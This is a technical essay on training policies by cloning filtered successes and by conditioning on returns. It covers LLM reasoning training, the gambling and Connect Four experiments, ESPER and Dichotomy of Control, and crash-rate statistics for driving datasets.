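If the checker is also deterministic, the text of an answer determines whether it passes. The skill share for a single question is then 100%, and the gain formula predicts that a perfect clone will always answer that question correctly. But repeating an answer that happened to be right, such as a guessed digit of π, doesn't help with other questions. The practical benefit depends on how well the model fits the successes and what it learns from them about new questions.

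*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that training only on correct answers matched or outperformed PPO and iterative DPO, two more elaborate methods. It also found that GRPO, another popular method, benefited mainly from discarding questions on which the sampled answers were all right or all wrong. Under a success filter, a model can learn little from such questions, because it either already answers them correctly or produces no correct answers to copy.

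Russo's claim that M is 1 whenever transitions are deterministic holds only for a fixed starting point. Training sets contain many questions, and the filter keeps more answers to the easy ones. Suppose a model answers one question correctly 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. If it attempts each question ten times, the filter keeps about nine answers to the easy question and one to the hard one. If both questions are equally common in use, the hard one makes up half of use but only a tenth of the filtered data, so M is 0.5/0.1 = 5.

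In *DART-Math*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured this tilt toward easy problems in MetaMathQA, a dataset of machine-written solutions to mathematics problems. The hardest problems were the largest group in the original training set, but the filter kept no solutions for 51.1% of them, and they supplied only 10.5% of the remaining solutions. Tong and colleagues built one training set by sampling until each problem had the same number of correct solutions, up to a cap on attempts, and another that gave harder problems more solutions. Models trained on these sets did better than models trained on an ordinary filtered set of about the same size.

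Keeping the same number of correct answers for each question also changes the training objective. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that averaging over only the successful answers to a question gives the direction that most rapidly raises the logarithm of its success rate. On a logarithmic scale, going from 1% to 2% counts as much as going from 50% to 100%, so hard questions get much more weight. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) reaches the same result for sampling until a fixed number of answers are correct, but says it is unclear whether the logarithm has a rigorous justification. A developer who cares about the average score may not want to optimize the logarithm.

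A fixed number of attempts per question can't fully achieve this weighting. If the model answers a question correctly 1% of the time, there is an 85% chance that 16 attempts will produce no correct answer to train on. *SERA* (2026) therefore gives more attempts to questions with lower success rates while keeping the total the same. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (Yao, Hao and colleagues, 2025) also adjusts the number of attempts per question, and reports that training converges two to four times faster.

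### Too few successes

With limited data, the clone copies chance variation in the sample as well as real differences between the actions. If the 60/40 filter keeps only 20 successes, there is a 13% chance that fewer than half of them used the better action, which would make the clone worse than the original policy. In Russo's bandit, the chance is still 42% with 100 successes. Clones improve on average by the amount the formula predicts, but a developer who trains only one may not get that improvement.

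Russo suggests measuring how far the trained policy has moved, because this requires no new attempts and the distance equals the relative improvement in the ideal case. Sampling error also makes this measure less reliable. In the bandit, 100 random successes would produce an average policy change of about 0.01 through sampling error alone, which is 100 times the true improvement. A large measured change could therefore mean that the filter found something useful or that the model fitted noise. Russo leaves open how well the measure works in realistic training.

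Long tasks can need far more data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a deterministic task in which the data needed to improve on the behaviour policy grows exponentially with the number of steps. For example, if success requires ten correct yes-or-no choices and the policy chooses at random, one attempt in 1,024 succeeds. With twenty choices, about one in a million does. The outcome depends only on the policy's choices, so every success is a perfect demonstration, but the dataset may not contain any successes.

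### A check that misses the goal

When the filter's check differs from the real goal, the guarantee disappears. Let Q̃(a) be the chance that an attempt passes the check after action a, and Ṽ the overall pass rate. Russo's analysis then gives, for a single choice,

$$V_{\text{new}} - V = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(Q, \tilde{Q})}{\tilde{V}}$$

The covariance is positive when actions that pass more often tend to succeed more often, and negative when they tend to succeed less often.

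Suppose a judge in the 60/40 example gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time, regardless of the action. These errors weaken the filter, just as the coin tosses did. The pass rates become 58% and 42%, and the clone's success rate rises to 51.6% instead of 52%.

If the judge's only mistake is to pass half the failures that follow the worse action, that action passes 70% of the time, against 60% for the better one. The clone then chooses the worse action more often, and its true success rate drops to 49.2%. More data would only make this result more certain. The best-quarter filter that kept only gambles failed in the same way.

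### Records from more than one policy

Russo's proof assumes that the recorded situation includes everything that affected the next action. Pooled records often break this assumption. For example, two drivers might contribute equally to a dataset that doesn't identify them. One approaches a junction too fast, which ends the attempt in failure 20% of the time, but then accelerates firmly and gets across in 90% of the remaining cases. The other approaches slowly and always reaches the junction safely, but then hesitates and gets across 10% of the time. Their overall success rates are 72% and 10%.

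Among the successes, 88% began with a fast approach, which reflects the skill of the driver who used it. A clone that sees only the current situation will therefore approach fast 88% of the time, even though a fast approach makes success less likely for either driver. The clone still succeeds 66% of the time, above the pooled average of 41%, but it would reach 80% if it always approached slowly.

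Russo recommends treating the full history as the situation when several policies produced the data. Here, the history would show which driver was at the wheel, but not that a slow approach followed by firm acceleration works best, because neither driver tried it.

Mixing drivers with different goals can do more harm. In *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) studied models that learn several tasks from shared records, with each attempt labelled by whatever it happened to achieve. They showed that this method first averages the policies for the different tasks, then favours the actions that worked for the task at hand. The second step improves on the average policy, but that average may be much worse than the policy that was originally pursuing the task. In their example with one choice and two tasks, the final policies earned about 13%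 less than the originals. Larger datasets and more powerful models don't fix this.

Missing observations, like the wave that the recording didn't capture, cause trouble even when all the demonstrations come from one expert driver. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) says that cloning is sound only if the record includes the causes of the demonstrator's actions and the demonstrator's policy doesn't change over time.

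*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives the example of highway footage from a drone, which doesn't show the tail light of the car in front. Keeping only the safe drives still leaves the tail light out of the data.

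## Keeping only the highest returns

Many tasks end with a score instead of a pass or a fail, so a developer who filters the records has to choose a cutoff. A strict cutoff works when luck affects all the actions about equally, because the best attempts then tend to contain the best actions. It can fail when a worse action has much more variable results, as happened with the earlier best-quarter filter.

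### When luck points the wrong way

Suppose an agent chooses equally often between two actions, and each action's returns follow a bell curve. The better action averages 5 and the worse one averages 4. A filter keeps every attempt whose return exceeds a threshold, and a clone learns from those attempts. The table gives the probability that the clone takes the better action. The standard deviation of the better action's returns is 2 throughout, while that of the worse action's is 2 in the middle column and 4 in the last.

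| Threshold | Both actions equally variable | Worse action twice as variable |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58% | 58% |
| 6 | 66% | 50% |
| 8 | 75% | 30% |
| 10 | 82% | 9% |

If two actions have equally variable returns, the one with the higher average return is more likely to clear any given threshold, and the ratio of its chance to the other's grows as the threshold rises. Luck makes the filter worse at separating better actions from worse ones, but a higher threshold partly makes up for this.

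When the worse action's returns vary more than the better action's, the filter helps at a threshold of 4, has no effect at 6 and does harm above 6. A return of 10 is 2.5 standard deviations above the better action's average but only 1.5 above the worse action's, so the worse action clears that threshold about 11 times as often. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes pursuing high returns in a random environment as a different optimisation problem, because it selects actions for their upper tail instead of their average.

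Some methods use such a threshold implicitly. In top-percent cloning, the cut-off depends on the data and rises when the developer keeps a smaller percentage. With a return-conditioned model, the operator sets the threshold by requesting a particular return.

### The gambling task

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) reduces the problem to one choice among three actions. The behaviour policy takes each action a third of the time.

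- The big gamble returns 5 or −15 with equal probability, so it averages −5.
- The small gamble returns 1 or −6 with equal probability, so it averages −2.5.
- The safe action always returns 1.

With unlimited data, a return-conditioned model takes each action as often as it appears among the attempts that achieved the requested return:

| Requested return | Resulting policy | Average return |
|---|---|---|
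| 5 | Always the big gamble | −5 |
| 1 | Small gamble 1/3 of the time, safe action 2/3 | −0.17 |
| −6 | Always the small gamble | −2.5 |
| −15 | Always the big gamble | −5 |

An operator who requests a return of 1 is asking for exactly what the best policy earns, and the safe action guarantees it. But half of all small gambles also return 1, so they make up a third of the matching attempts. A policy that imitates these attempts averages −2.5 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = −0.17. This is a loss, but it is better than the behaviour policy's average of −2.17.

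The model does much worse when the operator requests the highest return, 5. Only the big gamble returns 5, so the model always takes it and loses 5 on average. Requesting −15, the worst return in the records, would lead to the same policy, because only the big gamble produces that return too.

In longer tasks, a Decision Transformer's operator subtracts each reward from the target as it arrives, so an unlucky loss raises the amount still to earn. Suppose the agent plays the gambling task twice and the operator requests a total of 2. The model takes the small gamble first a third of the time and loses half of those gambles. In one attempt in six, the target for the second choice is therefore 8, which no action can return, so the training data contains no example of what to do next.

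### Discrimination and alignment

Russo gives a formula for how much a threshold helps or harms. It compares the threshold with the earlier filter that keeps each attempt with a probability equal to its rescaled return, which Russo calls a faithful filter. For a single choice,

$$\frac{\text{gain from the threshold}}{\text{gain from the faithful filter}} = \underbrace{\sqrt{\frac{\tilde{I}}{I}}}_{\text{discrimination}} \times \underbrace{\operatorname{Corr}(A, \tilde{A})}_{\text{alignment}}$$

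Here I is the action-influence defined earlier, which measures how much the actions' rescaled average returns vary relative to their overall average. Ĩ is the same measure for their chances of passing the threshold. A is an action's advantage in rescaled returns, and Ã is its advantage in the chance of passing. The correlation weights each action by how often the behaviour policy takes it.

For longer tasks, Russo proves the formula separately for each situation. The gain in each situation is the gain from using the new probabilities for one choice and then returning to the old policy.

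The gambling task illustrates both factors. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the average returns of its three actions are 0.5, 0.625 and 0.8.

| Attempts kept | Discrimination | Alignment | Average return of the clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| With probability equal to the rescaled return | 1 | 1 | −1.69 |
| Every return above 0 | 1.8 | 0.91 | −1.38 |
| Returns of exactly 1 | 4.3 | 0.995 | −0.17 |
| Returns of 5 only | 7.4 | −0.81 | −5 |

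The faithful filter can't lower the average return, but it barely separates the actions. Keeping only returns of exactly 1 separates them more than four times as sharply and ranks them correctly, so the improvement is about four times as large. Keeping only returns of 5 separates them most sharply, but it shifts the policy toward worse actions.

Russo's larger example has 100 actions with returns between 0 and 1. Ninety-nine of them average 0.5, but their individual returns tend to be near 0 or 1. These returns follow symmetric Beta distributions with parameters between 0.3 and 0.7. The remaining special action has returns that follow a Beta(18, 2) distribution, which averages 0.9 and usually gives values close to that. The behaviour policy picks among all 100 at random, so it takes the special action 1% of the time.

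A faithful filter raises the clone's rate of taking the special action to 1.8%. A threshold of 0.8 raises it to 3%, because the special action clears that threshold about 92% of the time and the others about 30% of the time. The benefit disappears at a threshold of around 0.97. At 0.99, the special action passes only 1.5% of the time, compared with about 7% for the others, whose returns are often almost exactly 1, so the clone takes the special action just 0.2% of the time.

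The average return changes little in this example, rising from 0.504 to about 0.512 with a threshold of 0.8 and falling to 0.501 with a threshold of 0.99. The clone's return can't fall much because the 99 ordinary actions are only slightly worse than the behaviour policy's average. In the gambling task, the favoured action is very poor, and the same mistake lowers the average return by 2.83.

These results are consistent with Russo's proof that keeping the successes never makes a policy worse, because the proof concerns the chance of passing the filter. Keeping only returns of 5 raises the clone's chance of returning 5 from one in six to one in two. That policy is better for someone who needs a return of 5 and has no use for anything less, but much worse for anyone who cares about the average return. In tasks that simply succeed or fail, raising the average return is the same as raising the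 chance of success.

A developer can't check alignment by inspecting the attempts the filter kept. The strictest gambling filter keeps only wins of 5 and discards all the losses of 15 that make the action a bad one.

### A guarantee for nearly deterministic tasks

Return-conditioned models do come with a guarantee when luck is rare enough. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove it for a task of H steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, unlimited data and a perfect fit. They make three assumptions:

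- **Return coverage.** From every starting situation, the behaviour policy achieves the requested return with probability at least α.
- **Near-determinism.** Each action in each situation has one usual reward and one usual next situation. The chance that either differs from the usual one is at most ε.
- **Consistent targets.** The operator subtracts each reward from the target as it arrives.

The model's average return J then falls short of the average requested return by no more than

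$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

Suppose a ten-step task has a highest possible return of 10, and the environment behaves unusually once in every 1,000 steps. If the behaviour policy achieves the requested return in 10% of its attempts, the shortfall is at most 0.001 × 12 × 100 = 1.2. If it does so in only 1% of them, the limit rises to 10.2, which guarantees nothing because no policy can fall short by more than 10.

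Rare targets are a problem because luck can explain a larger share of the attempts that reach them. If half of all attempts reach a target, an occasional fluke hardly affects the mix of actions in the successful attempts, but if only one in 1,000 reaches it, most of the successes may be flukes.

When ε is zero, the guarantee becomes exact, even if the starting situation is random. An operator who requests the best achievable return gets the best policy, provided that the behaviour policy sometimes achieves that return. In a deterministic task, actions that earned a high return once will earn it again from the same start.

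Brandfonbrener and colleagues also show how small amounts of luck can lead to a much worse policy. In one example, a safe action always returns 0.9, while a gamble returns 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. An operator who requests a return of 1 gets a policy that always gambles and averages 0.1. Requesting 0.9 avoids this, because only the safe action returns 0.9.

### A bias that no target removes

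Sometimes the operator has no better target return to request. In the earlier case from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, the good action succeeds 90% of the time but is rare in the records, and the common bad action succeeds 10% of the time. The operator can request only a return of 1, for a success, or 0, for a failure.

Requesting a return of 1 has the same effect as cloning the successes, so the model takes each action equally often and succeeds half the time. Requesting a return of 0 makes it take the good action about 1% of the time and succeed 11% of the time. Always taking the good action would succeed 90% of the time, but neither request produces that policy.

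Making the world less random doesn't help either, if the behaviour policy becomes correspondingly worse. Let the good action fail with probability ε and the bad action succeed with probability ε, and let the behaviour policy take the good action with probability ε. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{good action} \mid \text{return } 1) = \frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon) + (1-\varepsilon)\varepsilon} = \frac{1}{2}$$

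At ε = 1%, the model still chooses the good action only half the time and succeeds in 50% of its attempts, when 99% was possible. This is consistent with the bound, because successes become rarer at about the same rate as random surprises, so the ratio ε/α stays close to one half.

The cause here differs from the one in the gambling task. Keeping the successes is a faithful filter in this case, and at ε = 1% it raises the success rate from 2% to 50%. The policy falls short only because the good action was so rare in the records. An operator could safely run this model, while the model that always takes the big gamble is worse than the policy that produced its data.

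### The comparison with top-percent cloning

Brandfonbrener and colleagues find that return-conditioned models and top-percent cloning have almost the same guarantees. For cloning, α is the chance of reaching at least the cut-off, rather than the chance of achieving one exact return. The other difference is that return-conditioned models train on more data, because they also use the attempts that cloning discards.

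In principle, the extra data could help or hurt overall. It may help if poor attempts contain useful information about how to move or steer, but it also makes the model's task harder, since the model has to learn what to do for every return and not just for high ones.

Omori and colleagues' results suggest that both effects are real. Their Decision Transformer scored 75.4 on average when trained on all the locomotion attempts and 72.9 when trained on only the best 10%, so it had learned something from the worse attempts. Plain cloning of the same 10% scored 78.2, so what the Decision Transformer learned from the worse attempts did not make up for its other disadvantages. Omori and colleagues suggest overfitting and poor credit assignment as possible reasons. They also point out that, when rewards only mark success or failure, the requested return only separates good attempts from bad ones,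 which a filter does with less computation.

Both methods also have weaknesses unrelated to luck. In one experiment by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, a point moves around a plane, gaining 1 for each step in a central goal region and losing 1 for each step in a surrounding "ring of fire". The records come from a random walk, which usually spends longer in the ring than in the goal, so almost no recorded attempt has a positive return. The return-conditioned models never learned to achieve a positive return, even though the environment was deterministic. They did well when the reward instead rose gradually towards the goal.

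The models also couldn't reliably combine the good first half of one attempt with the good second half of another, which researchers call stitching. On most of the benchmark datasets Brandfonbrener and colleagues tried, methods that estimate the value of actions beat both cloning and return conditioning. The gap was widest in mazes where success required stitching. Return conditioning did well, though, on a dataset of only 25 human demonstrations of a robot hand turning a pen.

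### Why the benchmarks looked good

Researchers first tested return-conditioned models mainly on simulated walking robots and Atari games. Paster and colleagues point out that these tasks are deterministic or nearly so. Nature's advantages in the luck-and-skill identity are therefore at or near zero, and a high return is good evidence of good actions. In such tasks, a developer can keep the top 10% of demonstrations, or an operator can request a very high return, with little risk of selecting a gamble.

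Some of these tasks are random only in their starting situation, where the guarantee of Brandfonbrener and colleagues allows randomness. In the robot-arm tasks used by Omori and colleagues, for example, the simulator places the cube somewhere new in every attempt, but the robot can see the cube before it moves.

The good scores on these benchmarks are genuine, but they are weak evidence of performance in driving, conversation or any other activity where the same action can lead to different results. *STORI* (2025), a benchmark and taxonomy for random environments, addresses this gap by adding controlled kinds of randomness to Atari games.

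### ESPER: replacing the return with an average

Paster and colleagues propose ESPER (environment-stochasticity-independent representations). It keeps the return-conditioned model but labels each recorded attempt with the average return of attempts with similar behaviour, rather than the return that the attempt happened to earn.

The idea comes from a theorem about which requests a model can reliably fulfil. If knowing an attempt's outcome changes the odds of what the world did after each action, the outcome depended partly on luck, and a model can't achieve it every time. In the gambling task, the big gamble wins in every attempt that returned 5, but no policy can make it always win. If knowing the outcome doesn't change those odds, a policy that learns from the attempts with that outcome will reproduce them in the right proportions.

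ESPER looks for such labels in three phases.

**First, it sorts the attempts into clusters.** One neural network reads each attempt and assigns it a cluster label, I. A second network tries to predict the agent's action from the situation and the label. A third tries to predict the next situation from everything that has happened so far, plus the label. The clustering network learns by minimising

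$$-\beta_{\text{act}} \log p(a_t \mid s_t, I) + \beta_{\text{adv}} \log p(s_{t+1} \mid s_0, a_0, \ldots, s_t, a_t, I)$$

The first term falls when the label helps to predict the agent's actions, and the second falls when the label makes the next situation harder to predict. The third network is trained to predict that situation as well as it can, so its training works against the second term. A label meaning "took the big gamble" helps to predict the action without revealing the result. The second term penalises a label meaning "took the big gamble and won" because it would help the third network to predict the result. The developer sets the two β values to balance the terms.

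Next, it averages the returns in each cluster. If the clusters in the gambling task match the three actions, their labels become −5, −2.5 and 1, so a win and a loss from the same gamble get the same label.

Finally, it trains an ordinary return-conditioned model on the new labels. An operator who requests a return of 1 gets the safe action every time, because no gamble is labeled 1 any more.

In a deterministic world, the third network can already predict everything, so the penalty has no effect. Each attempt can then have its own cluster, so ESPER becomes ordinary return conditioning. On nine walking-robot datasets, ESPER scored 64 on average and the Decision Transformer scored 63.

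Paster and colleagues tested it on three tasks with substantial luck. They also tested Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), which estimates action values and deliberately errs on the low side to avoid unfamiliar actions. Besides the gambling task, they used two games:

- **Connect Four.** The opponent plays perfectly, except that it has a 20% chance of not blocking in the rightmost column when it should. Half the data came from a player that was usually perfect and half from one that only ever stacked the rightmost column and hoped. A win earns 1 and a loss −1.
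- **2048.** The player slides numbered tiles together, and a new tile appears at random after each move. The agent earns 1 if it makes a 128 tile. The data came from a trained expert and a player that moved at random.

The table gives each method's best average return, with the standard deviation over three training runs in brackets. A perfect policy would average 1 in the gambling task and Connect Four, and at most 1 in the game 2048.

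| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 (0.24) | 1.0 (0.0) | 1.0 (0.0) |
| Connect Four | 0.8 (0.07), or at most 0.2 | 0.61 (0.05) | 0.99 (0.03) |
| 2048 | 0.57 (0.05) | 0.70 (0.09) | 0.81 (0.06) |

Paster and colleagues report two incompatible scores for the Decision Transformer in Connect Four. They list 0.8 in their results table, but in their discussion they give a maximum of 0.2, which is equivalent to winning 60% of games. The lower figure seems more likely, because when they repeated the experiments with a simpler neural network in place of the transformer, it scored 0.24 (0.15) in Connect Four. In the other two tasks, the two networks' scores differed by no more than 0.03. ESPER ranks first with either figure, but return conditioning did better than CQL if 0.8 is correct and worse if 0.2 is.

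The gambling result is close to the calculated −0.17, given how much the training runs varied. In the 2048 experiment, increasing the data from 5% of the records to all five million steps did not improve the Decision Transformer, but it moved ESPER's results closer to the requested returns.

Operators also benefit from knowing what result a target will produce. In the game 2048, they could set ESPER to win anywhere from about 30% to 80% of its games. This is useful in offline learning, where operators can't test a series of targets in the real world to find one that works. The Decision Transformer's scores above depend on finding its best target by trial, so they somewhat overstate its performance.

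ESPER needs a reasonably good prediction of what the world will do next, and it trains two networks against each other, which can be unstable. Different runs may also sort the same attempts into different clusters. In the gambling experiments, agents did worse when their labels had revealed information about the outcome that the third network was supposed to predict.

### Dichotomy of Control

*Dichotomy of Control* starts with an even more lopsided choice. One action returns 100 with probability 1% and otherwise nothing, while the other always returns 10. When an operator requests a return of 100, the policy always chooses the first action and gets 1 on average.

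The method (DoC) labels each attempt with a list of numbers, z, that describes the agent's future behaviour. Unlike ESPER, it does not reduce z to an average return before training the policy. Two different behaviours can have the same average return, and *Dichotomy of Control* warns that a policy trained on the average alone would blend them.

DoC requires that z have zero mutual information with each reward and each next situation, given the history and the current action. In other words, someone who already knows the history and the action must learn nothing more about the world's response from seeing z. Including rewards fills a gap in ESPER, which removes information about random situations but not about random rewards. The method then works as follows:

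1. An encoder reads the coming steps of a recorded attempt and produces z.
2. The policy learns to predict the recorded action from the history, the current situation and z.
3. Another network uses z to try to tell the real reward and next situation from randomly chosen ones. The encoder learns to make this impossible.
4. A value network learns the average return that goes with each z, and a further network learns which values of z can occur from a given start.
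5. When the agent runs, the program draws many possible values of z, picks the one with the highest estimated return and gives it to the policy.

If the networks fit perfectly and the data reflects the real world, the policy's average return exactly equals the value network's prediction. *Dichotomy of Control* proves this for policies that use the whole history, and for policies that use only the current situation if the world's responses depend only on the current situation and action.

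The same paper found an error in the original proof for ESPER. Suppose an agent makes two yes-or-no choices, and one cluster contains the attempts yes-yes and no-no. A policy without memory learns to choose yes half the time at each step, so it sometimes produces yes-no, which belongs to a different cluster. Paster and colleagues corrected their theorem to require a policy with memory. They report that policies without memory still work well in practice.

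DoC's first test was the case with no good target, using 1,000 recorded attempts and varying the good action's success rate from 50% to 90%. Return conditioning and cloning the successes both favoured neither action. DoC matched the best possible policy at every setting because it compares each behaviour's average return, so the good action's rarity in the records no longer counts against it.

The second test was FrozenLake, a small grid on which the agent often slips sideways. The researchers recorded 100 attempts by a trained agent, replacing some of its moves with random ones to make the data worse. With 30% random moves, DoC and the Decision Transformer performed about equally well. With 50%, DoC performed better at every level of slipperiness. With 70%, the Decision Transformer did hardly better than cloning everything, while DoC still learned a reasonable policy. The problem is evidently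 much harder to see with good data, since most of an expert's successes involve sensible actions anyway.

The third test added random disturbances to simulated robots. DoC generally beat the Decision Transformer, with larger gains on robots that are harder to control, such as the humanoid. A simpler method, which limits how much information z can carry about the future but doesn't separate actions from luck, also did well on some tasks. However, its performance depended heavily on one setting, and a poor choice made it fail on a simple reaching task.

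ESPER and DoC both rely on averages to cancel luck, which works only when there are enough similar attempts. If returns have a standard deviation of 10 and only four attempts show a certain behaviour, the standard error of their average return is 5. A program that chooses among many such groups by highest average may still pick one that was lucky.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

More recent work has mostly accepted that this problem exists without measuring its effects again. Omori and colleagues list two major problems with Decision Transformers: they fail in highly random environments and can't stitch trajectories together. Filtered cloning responds to luck in much the same way as Decision Transformers. The paper's experiments favour filtered cloning, but they use near-deterministic tasks, so they don't show that it handles luck any better.

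Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, reused the 2048 data of Paster and colleagues. They noticed that a Decision Transformer receives the whole series of past targets, although only the latest one carries information about the future. The differences between earlier targets are rewards the agent has already collected. Their simpler model uses only the latest target, which shortens its input by a third. It outperformed the Decision Transformer in the walking-robot tasks and did no worse in 2048.

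That is a useful result about efficiency, but the change doesn't alter the return labels. A lucky game of 2048 still has the same return as a well-played one, so the simpler model is still trained to copy both. Wang and colleagues compared their model with the original Decision Transformer on 2048, but not with ESPER.

Opponents are another source of luck. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) points out that a high return in a competitive game may mean only that the opponent played badly. An earlier method, the Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer, replaces each recorded return with an estimate of what the agent would earn against the most damaging opponent, so a move that worked only because of a blunder no longer gets a high value. But the estimate is accurate only if the game itself is deterministic. In a game with dice, a lucky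 roll can still make the estimate wrong.

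## Keeping the drives that ended without a crash

Filtering for high returns can select lucky gambles, but dropping only the drives that crashed removes almost none of the data, because nearly all drives, even careless ones, end without a crash.

Suppose careful drivers crash once in 100,000 trips and careless drivers twice, and each group makes half of a million recorded trips. On average, the careful drivers crash 5 times and the careless ones 10 times. The filter removes those 15 trips, so the careful share of the data rises from 0.5 to

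$$\frac{499{,}995}{999{,}985} \approx 0.5000025$$

Over 40 billion trips, a policy cloned from the filtered records would have one fewer crash than one cloned from all the records. Always driving carefully would prevent 200,000 crashes over the same trips. The gain formula for a success filter gives the same small gain, because skill explains less than two millionths of the variance in outcomes here.

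More data of the same kind doesn't help. With 100 million trips, the filter removes about 1,500 instead of 15, but the careful share is still 0.5000025 because it depends on the crash rates, not the number of trips. The filter discards the crashes, which contain nearly all of the evidence. The extra trips would help an analyst who kept the crashes and knew which group each driver belonged to. In ten million trips, the careless group would have about 100 crashes and the careful group about 50, a gap of four standard errors.

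Filtering also treats every crash alike, because the most it can do is drop the trip, whether the crash dented a bumper or killed someone.

Suppose the developer also wants fast arrivals and keeps only crash-free trips that finish on time. If careless drivers are on time in 60% of trips and careful drivers in 40%, careful drivers' share of the kept trips falls to 40%, and the clone's crash rate rises from 1.5 to 1.6 per 100,000 trips. A much smaller advantage would also outweigh the crash filter. If careful drivers were on time in 90% of trips, an on-time rate of 90.001% among careless drivers would be enough.

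### How rare crashes are

Real crash rates are close to those in this example. *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), from the US road-safety agency NHTSA, estimates 6.18 million police-reported crashes over 3.29 trillion miles, or one per 533,000 miles. Many crashes involve more than one vehicle, so the rate per vehicle is higher. Vehicle counts from the National Safety Council (NSC) imply that each vehicle is in one police-reported crash per 301,000 miles, or one crash per 141,000 miles if unreported crashes are included.

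At those rates, filtering a million ten-mile trips would remove about 33 for reported crashes, or 71 for crashes of any kind. The standard research datasets contain almost no collisions, so the filter would remove even less from them.

Deaths are far rarer. NHTSA recorded 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024, and in *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026) it estimates 1.02 for the first half of 2026.

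Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety on the road. The easiest case is a fleet that never fails. If the failure rate per mile is F, the chance of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − F)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than F, a tester needs enough miles to bring that chance down to 5%:

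$$n = \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-F)} \approx \frac{3}{F}$$

A fleet that does have failures needs many more miles to show that it beats human drivers. The table gives Kalra and Paddock's results, which use 2013 rates, next to the same calculations with newer rates.

| What the fleet has to show | Deaths, 2013 rate | Deaths, early 2026 rate | Reported crashes, 2013 rate | Reported crashes, 2024 rate |
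|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 294 million | 1.6 million | 1.6 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion miles | 12 billion | 65 million | 66 million |

The second row assumes that the fleet is 20% safer and that the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The figures for deaths have grown because safer roads have made deaths rarer, and rarer events take longer to measure.

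These calculations treat the human rate as known. Telling two individual drivers apart is harder, because the tester has to estimate both of their rates, λ₁ and λ₂. With the same standards of proof, each driver needs roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2\,(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2)}{(\lambda_1 - \lambda_2)^2}$$

miles. Suppose one driver has a reported crash every 450,000 miles and the other every 225,000, which averages out near the national rate. Each would have to drive more than 8 million miles. At 15,000 miles a year, that would take over 500 years.

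*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a system safety mailing list, objects that Kalra and Paddock ignore everything about a car except its accident-free miles. Developers take many precautions before putting a car on the road, so the miles add to confidence they already have. The post concedes that strong claims are hard to prove, and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on confidence beforehand. The same is true of demonstrations, where a clean record adds little to whatever else a developer knows about a driver.

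### Near misses, time to collision and hard braking

Warning signs that occur more often than crashes could reveal a driver's risk in fewer miles. To see how much they would help a filter, suppose careless drivers always have twice as many of them as careful drivers. The rates below are invented, and each row starts with a million trips, half by each group.

| Event that removes a trip | Careful drivers | Careless drivers | Trips removed | Careful share afterwards |
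|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 1 in 100,000 | 2 in 100,000 | 15 | 50.00025% |
| Near miss | 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 | 1,500 | 50.025% |
| Hard braking | 1 in 10 | 2 in 10 | 150,000 | 52.9% |

Dropping every trip with a near miss still does almost nothing, but counting each driver's near misses is much more useful. If near misses are 100 times as common as crashes, telling apart the two drivers in the earlier comparison takes about 83,000 miles of driving from each, instead of more than 8 million. A developer could then leave out all of the careless driver's trips, including the thousands that ended well.

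Using near-crashes in place of crashes works only if drivers with more near-crashes also have more crashes. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) cites two conditions that earlier researchers proposed for this substitution: the two kinds of event should have similar causes, and their frequencies should be strongly correlated.

Li and colleagues tested whether hard braking correlates with crashes on stretches of road in California and Virginia. They compared braking data from cars running Android Auto with ten years of police-reported crashes. Arora and Li (2026), in *Hard-braking events as indicators of road segment crash risk*, define hard braking as a deceleration of more than 3 metres per second squared. Hard braking appeared on 18 times as many stretches of road as crashes did. One freeway merge in the San Francisco Bay Area had a hard-braking rate about 70 times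 the average for California freeways, and a crash about every six weeks for a decade.

After adjustment for road type, ramps and lanes, stretches of road with more hard braking had more crashes in both Virginia and California. If the regression uses natural logarithms, twice as much hard braking is associated with about 17% more crashes in Virginia but only 1.4% more in California. Both results are statistically significant, but the relationship in California would be too weak to help much in choosing demonstrations.

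Arora and Li say that their results don't support conclusions about driving behaviour independent of location. A driver who brakes hard at that Bay Area merge may be reacting well to someone else's bad lane change. A filter that drops hard braking would discard this demonstration and keep one from a careless driver who happened to find a gap.

Studies that follow individual drivers are closer to what a developer needs. *Do Elevated Gravitational-Force Events While Driving Predict Crashes and Near Crashes?* (2012) tracked 42 newly licensed teenagers in Virginia for 18 months. Scientific American's *New Driver Style Predicts Crash Risk* reports that they braked hard or turned sharply anywhere from almost zero to 50 times per 100 miles, and that those who did so most often had more crashes and near misses. But the study recorded 242 near misses and only 37 crashes. Since a near miss often involves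 braking or swerving hard, part of that relationship may come from counting similar events twice.

*Behavior-based Predictive Safety Analytics* (Engström, Miller and colleagues, 2019) used far more data, covering 2,458 drivers from a large US study that put cameras and sensors in ordinary cars. Its models used driving style, demographics and behavioural history. They were fairly good at identifying drivers who had crashes or near-crashes, but less good at identifying those who had actual crashes. A risk score validated on the two combined may therefore be worse at identifying drivers who crash. Fleet managers and insurers already use risk scores, including counts of hard braking per mile.

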